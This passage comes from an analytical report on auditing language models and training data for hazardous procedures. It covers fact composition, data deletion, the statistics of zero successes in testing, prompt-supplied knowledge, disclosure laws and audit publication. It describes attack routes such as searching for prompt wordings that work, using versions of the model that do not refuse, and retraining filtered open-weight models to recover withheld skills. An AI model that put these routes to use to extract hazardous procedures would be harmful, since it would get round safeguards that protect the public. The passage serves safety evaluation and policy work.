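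That reassurance depends on the model answering immediately. Detkov and colleagues switched off written reasoning, and the two studies of artificial facts also examined what models can combine without it. A model that reasons in writing can write down the first fact and then use it to find the second. Writing a procedure has some of the same effect, because the model can draw on each finished step as it continues. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, the same three models combined up to three facts at least 94% of the time.

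Smaller models may struggle even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of this using facts about birth years and eight-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. On a two-step question with three possible answers, the best models were right about half of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared after 500 tokens of background text.

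None of these experiments required a model to assemble a procedure. They show that the second premise can fail for single facts, but give little reason to think the models they tested could deduce a long procedure from scattered hints. Filling one gap in a procedure that the corpus mostly contains would take a much smaller inference.

### What deleting one page achieves

When an audit finds a hazardous page, the developer usually deletes it. Whether this helps depends on how much of the same information the model can learn from the rest of the corpus.

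Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied this with chess. They trained models only on games without a check, which is an attack on the king that the player must answer at once, then gave them new games up to the first check. The models' top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained normally.

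The models had learned less about which replies are legal. One test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, but a different move was legal in each position. The models preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% to 78% of pairs, depending on their size, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained normally. So they had learned nearly everything about choosing a good reply, and part of the rule itself, from games without a single check.

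A second experiment shows the opposite. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. Marosi and Antal trained a model to predict everything in such lines except those digits. Where a ring should have closed, the model gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004. The digit is a convention of the notation, and apparently the model could not work it out from anything else in the data.

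Procedures probably contain both widely repeated knowledge and details found on only one page. Deleting one page on glazing nuts would hardly affect what a model learns about the general method, which many other pages teach, but it could remove a cooking time that no other page gives. An auditor can't tell which case applies by reading the page, because that depends on what the other pages contain, and perhaps on how well they agree. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier findings that models absorb more from a source when other training text supports it.

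A developer who wants to remove the general method would have to remove related material too. When Marosi and Antal trained a chess model without other positions in which a move would expose the king, their estimate of what the rest of the data contributed fell by 63%. Removing random positions instead lowered it by 19% or 33%. For a hazardous procedure, the related material would include ordinary laboratory methods, which many people need a model to help with.

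### No success in 300 attempts

The third premise is about testing, where an auditor can at least put a number on part of the doubt. Suppose the auditor asks a model for a hazardous procedure 300 times and never gets a complete one. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

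$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 trials, this gives 0.99%. At that rate, 1,000 people who each asked once would get about ten complete procedures between them.

| Trials without a success | Highest compatible success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010 |

How an auditor divides the trials matters as much as how many there are. If the 300 trials cover 30 procedures with ten attempts each, the average success rate is probably below 1%, but the rate for any single procedure could be as high as 26%. A model that supplies one procedure a quarter of the time is a serious problem even if it fails on the other 29.

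Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, ran each of its automated biology tests three times. Three runs are enough to estimate an average score over a few hundred questions, but a model that misses a question all three times could still be able to answer it correctly more than half the time.

Grading errors raise the upper limit on the true success rate. GPT-6 Luna wrongly flagged 43% of sound laboratory protocols. A grader with that error rate would recognise only 57% of complete procedures, so zero recorded successes in 300 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

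The formula's weakest assumption is that the trials are independent. If the model refused all 300 requests for the same reason, the auditor has in effect observed one refusal 300 times. The formula also treats the trials as a random sample of the attempts that matter, but they are only a sample of the auditor's own prompts, and an attacker looks for a wording that works and then reuses it. More trials of the same kind reduce the statistical uncertainty but correct neither problem, so an auditor with a limited budget should probably spend much of it on varied prompts and on versions of the model that do not refuse.

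A score near zero is also a poor guide to how easily further training would bring a skill out. Marosi and Antal took models that scored near the bottom on a skill whose training data they had withheld, then trained them on that data. The models' scores before this training predicted which of two models would need less data only 53% of the time, close to chance. Predictions based on how well a similar model that had trained on the skill performed at the same stage of general progress were right for 85% of pairs. However, an outside auditor would have to train that similar model first.

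### What a user can add

Even perfect tests of a model on its own would not settle the fourth premise, because a filtered model can still use text supplied in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found. The gain can be large when the model has to combine several facts. On questions that required six facts, Detkov and colleagues' three models scored 2% to 6% from memory. When the prompt contained the facts, hidden among 16 similar chains of facts, their scores rose to between 36% and 71%. The models already knew each fact, so the supplied text helped them combine what they knew. A real user would still have to find the right pages, although an assistant with web search could do some of that work.

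If a model's weights are open, users can also add knowledge by training it further. Marosi and Antal trained a seven-billion-parameter model after removing 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust. Only 18% of its attempts at Rust functions compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training on the unfiltered corpus. The filtered model closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. By the end, 37% of its attempts compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

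Marosi and Antal's result seems to contradict the Deep Ignorance result, in which filtered models resisted retraining. Marosi and Antal point out that the Deep Ignorance attack used only 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining, while theirs used up to 13%. They also found that as models improved on everything else, the models needed less of the withheld data. A clean result for one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor, even if the developer applies the same filter.

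An auditor can test the model with search and file access switched on, but the web changes and new tools appear. Any finding about the fourth premise therefore applies to the tools tested and the date of the test, and the auditor should state both.

### Who can run which audit

Which premises an auditor can examine depends on what the developer has released.

| What is public | Examples | Corpus audit | Tracing | Model audit |
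|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Olmo, Apertus | Yes | Yes | Yes, including further training |
| Weights only | Llama 3.1, gpt-oss | No | No | Yes, including further training |
| Neither | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No | Only through the developer's service |

For the models in the last two rows, outsiders can search a public collection such as Common Crawl as a substitute for the training data. If they find a hazardous page, the developer may have trained on it or filtered it out. If they find nothing, the model may still have learned the procedure from books, licensed data or the developer's own crawl.

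The developer of a closed model can run all three audits itself. Everyone else then has to trust a company that has an interest in a clean result, unless the company gives an independent auditor confidential access.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, providers must report the types of data and their rough size, the main public datasets, and which crawlers collected web pages and when. They must also list the web domains from which they took the most content, generally the top 10%, with a lighter duty for small companies. Finally, they must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content.

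California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources, the approximate number and type of data points, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why.

Neither rule would reveal whether a corpus contains a hazardous procedure. A list of domains might lead an auditor to a suspicious forum, but it does not identify individual pages, and a rare procedure could easily be on a site too small for the list. Removing illegal content can also leave hazardous content in place, since a published virology paper is legal. A developer could comply with both rules without disclosing how many documents a safety filter removed or missed.

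Voluntary reports can contain just as little detail. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, but its long technical report covers safety filtering of that data in a single paragraph. The paragraph mentions removing duplicates, sexual content and some personal data, without giving the share removed, and leaves detection of specific harms to future work. A reader at least knows not to assume that Reflection filtered out weapons procedures.

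The Apertus team published the full code for preparing its training data. It filtered toxic text in nine languages and left the data for less common languages unfiltered. Outsiders can see that gap, and look for hazardous material there, only because the team disclosed it.

### When an audit becomes an index of hazards

An attacker could use the same disclosure. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe their index as "effectively an offline, curated, open web search engine", and they released the code for building it. Such an index can support searches that a commercial search engine might block, and it may preserve pages that have since disappeared from the web. They couldn't publish their dictionary of slurs because of its terms of use, but they printed their list of chemical terms, with counts for each language. Most of those chemicals are well known, so the list probably helps nobody much.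 A similar list of obscure terms, sorted by how many usable pages each one finds, would be more useful to an attacker.

The case for publishing audits is that secret ones are hard to trust. Outsiders can't tell whether the search terms were sensible, whether the auditor looked in more than one language, or whether the developer chose tests that it expected to pass. Once an audit is published, other people can find its mistakes, as happened with the long answers in WMDP. When a corpus is public, an attacker can search it without the auditor's help, so publishing a count adds little risk.

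That last argument does not apply to the most valuable results. Finding ten complete procedures among a billion documents takes a great deal of computing and expert judgement, and a published list of them would let anyone skip that work. Deleting the pages from the next version of the corpus would not help much if people had already downloaded the old one. Publishing exactly which procedures a model failed to produce is also risky, because it would show an attacker which ones to look for elsewhere.

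An auditor can reasonably publish what readers need to judge the audit and withhold what would help someone find the material. The published report could give the broad categories of hazard, the languages and share of the corpus searched, the share of planted test documents the search found, and the number of trials and the limit they imply. The auditor would withhold the specific search terms, document identifiers, completeness scores and successful prompts. A second auditor with confidential access could then repeat part of the work, including a sample of the searches that found nothing.
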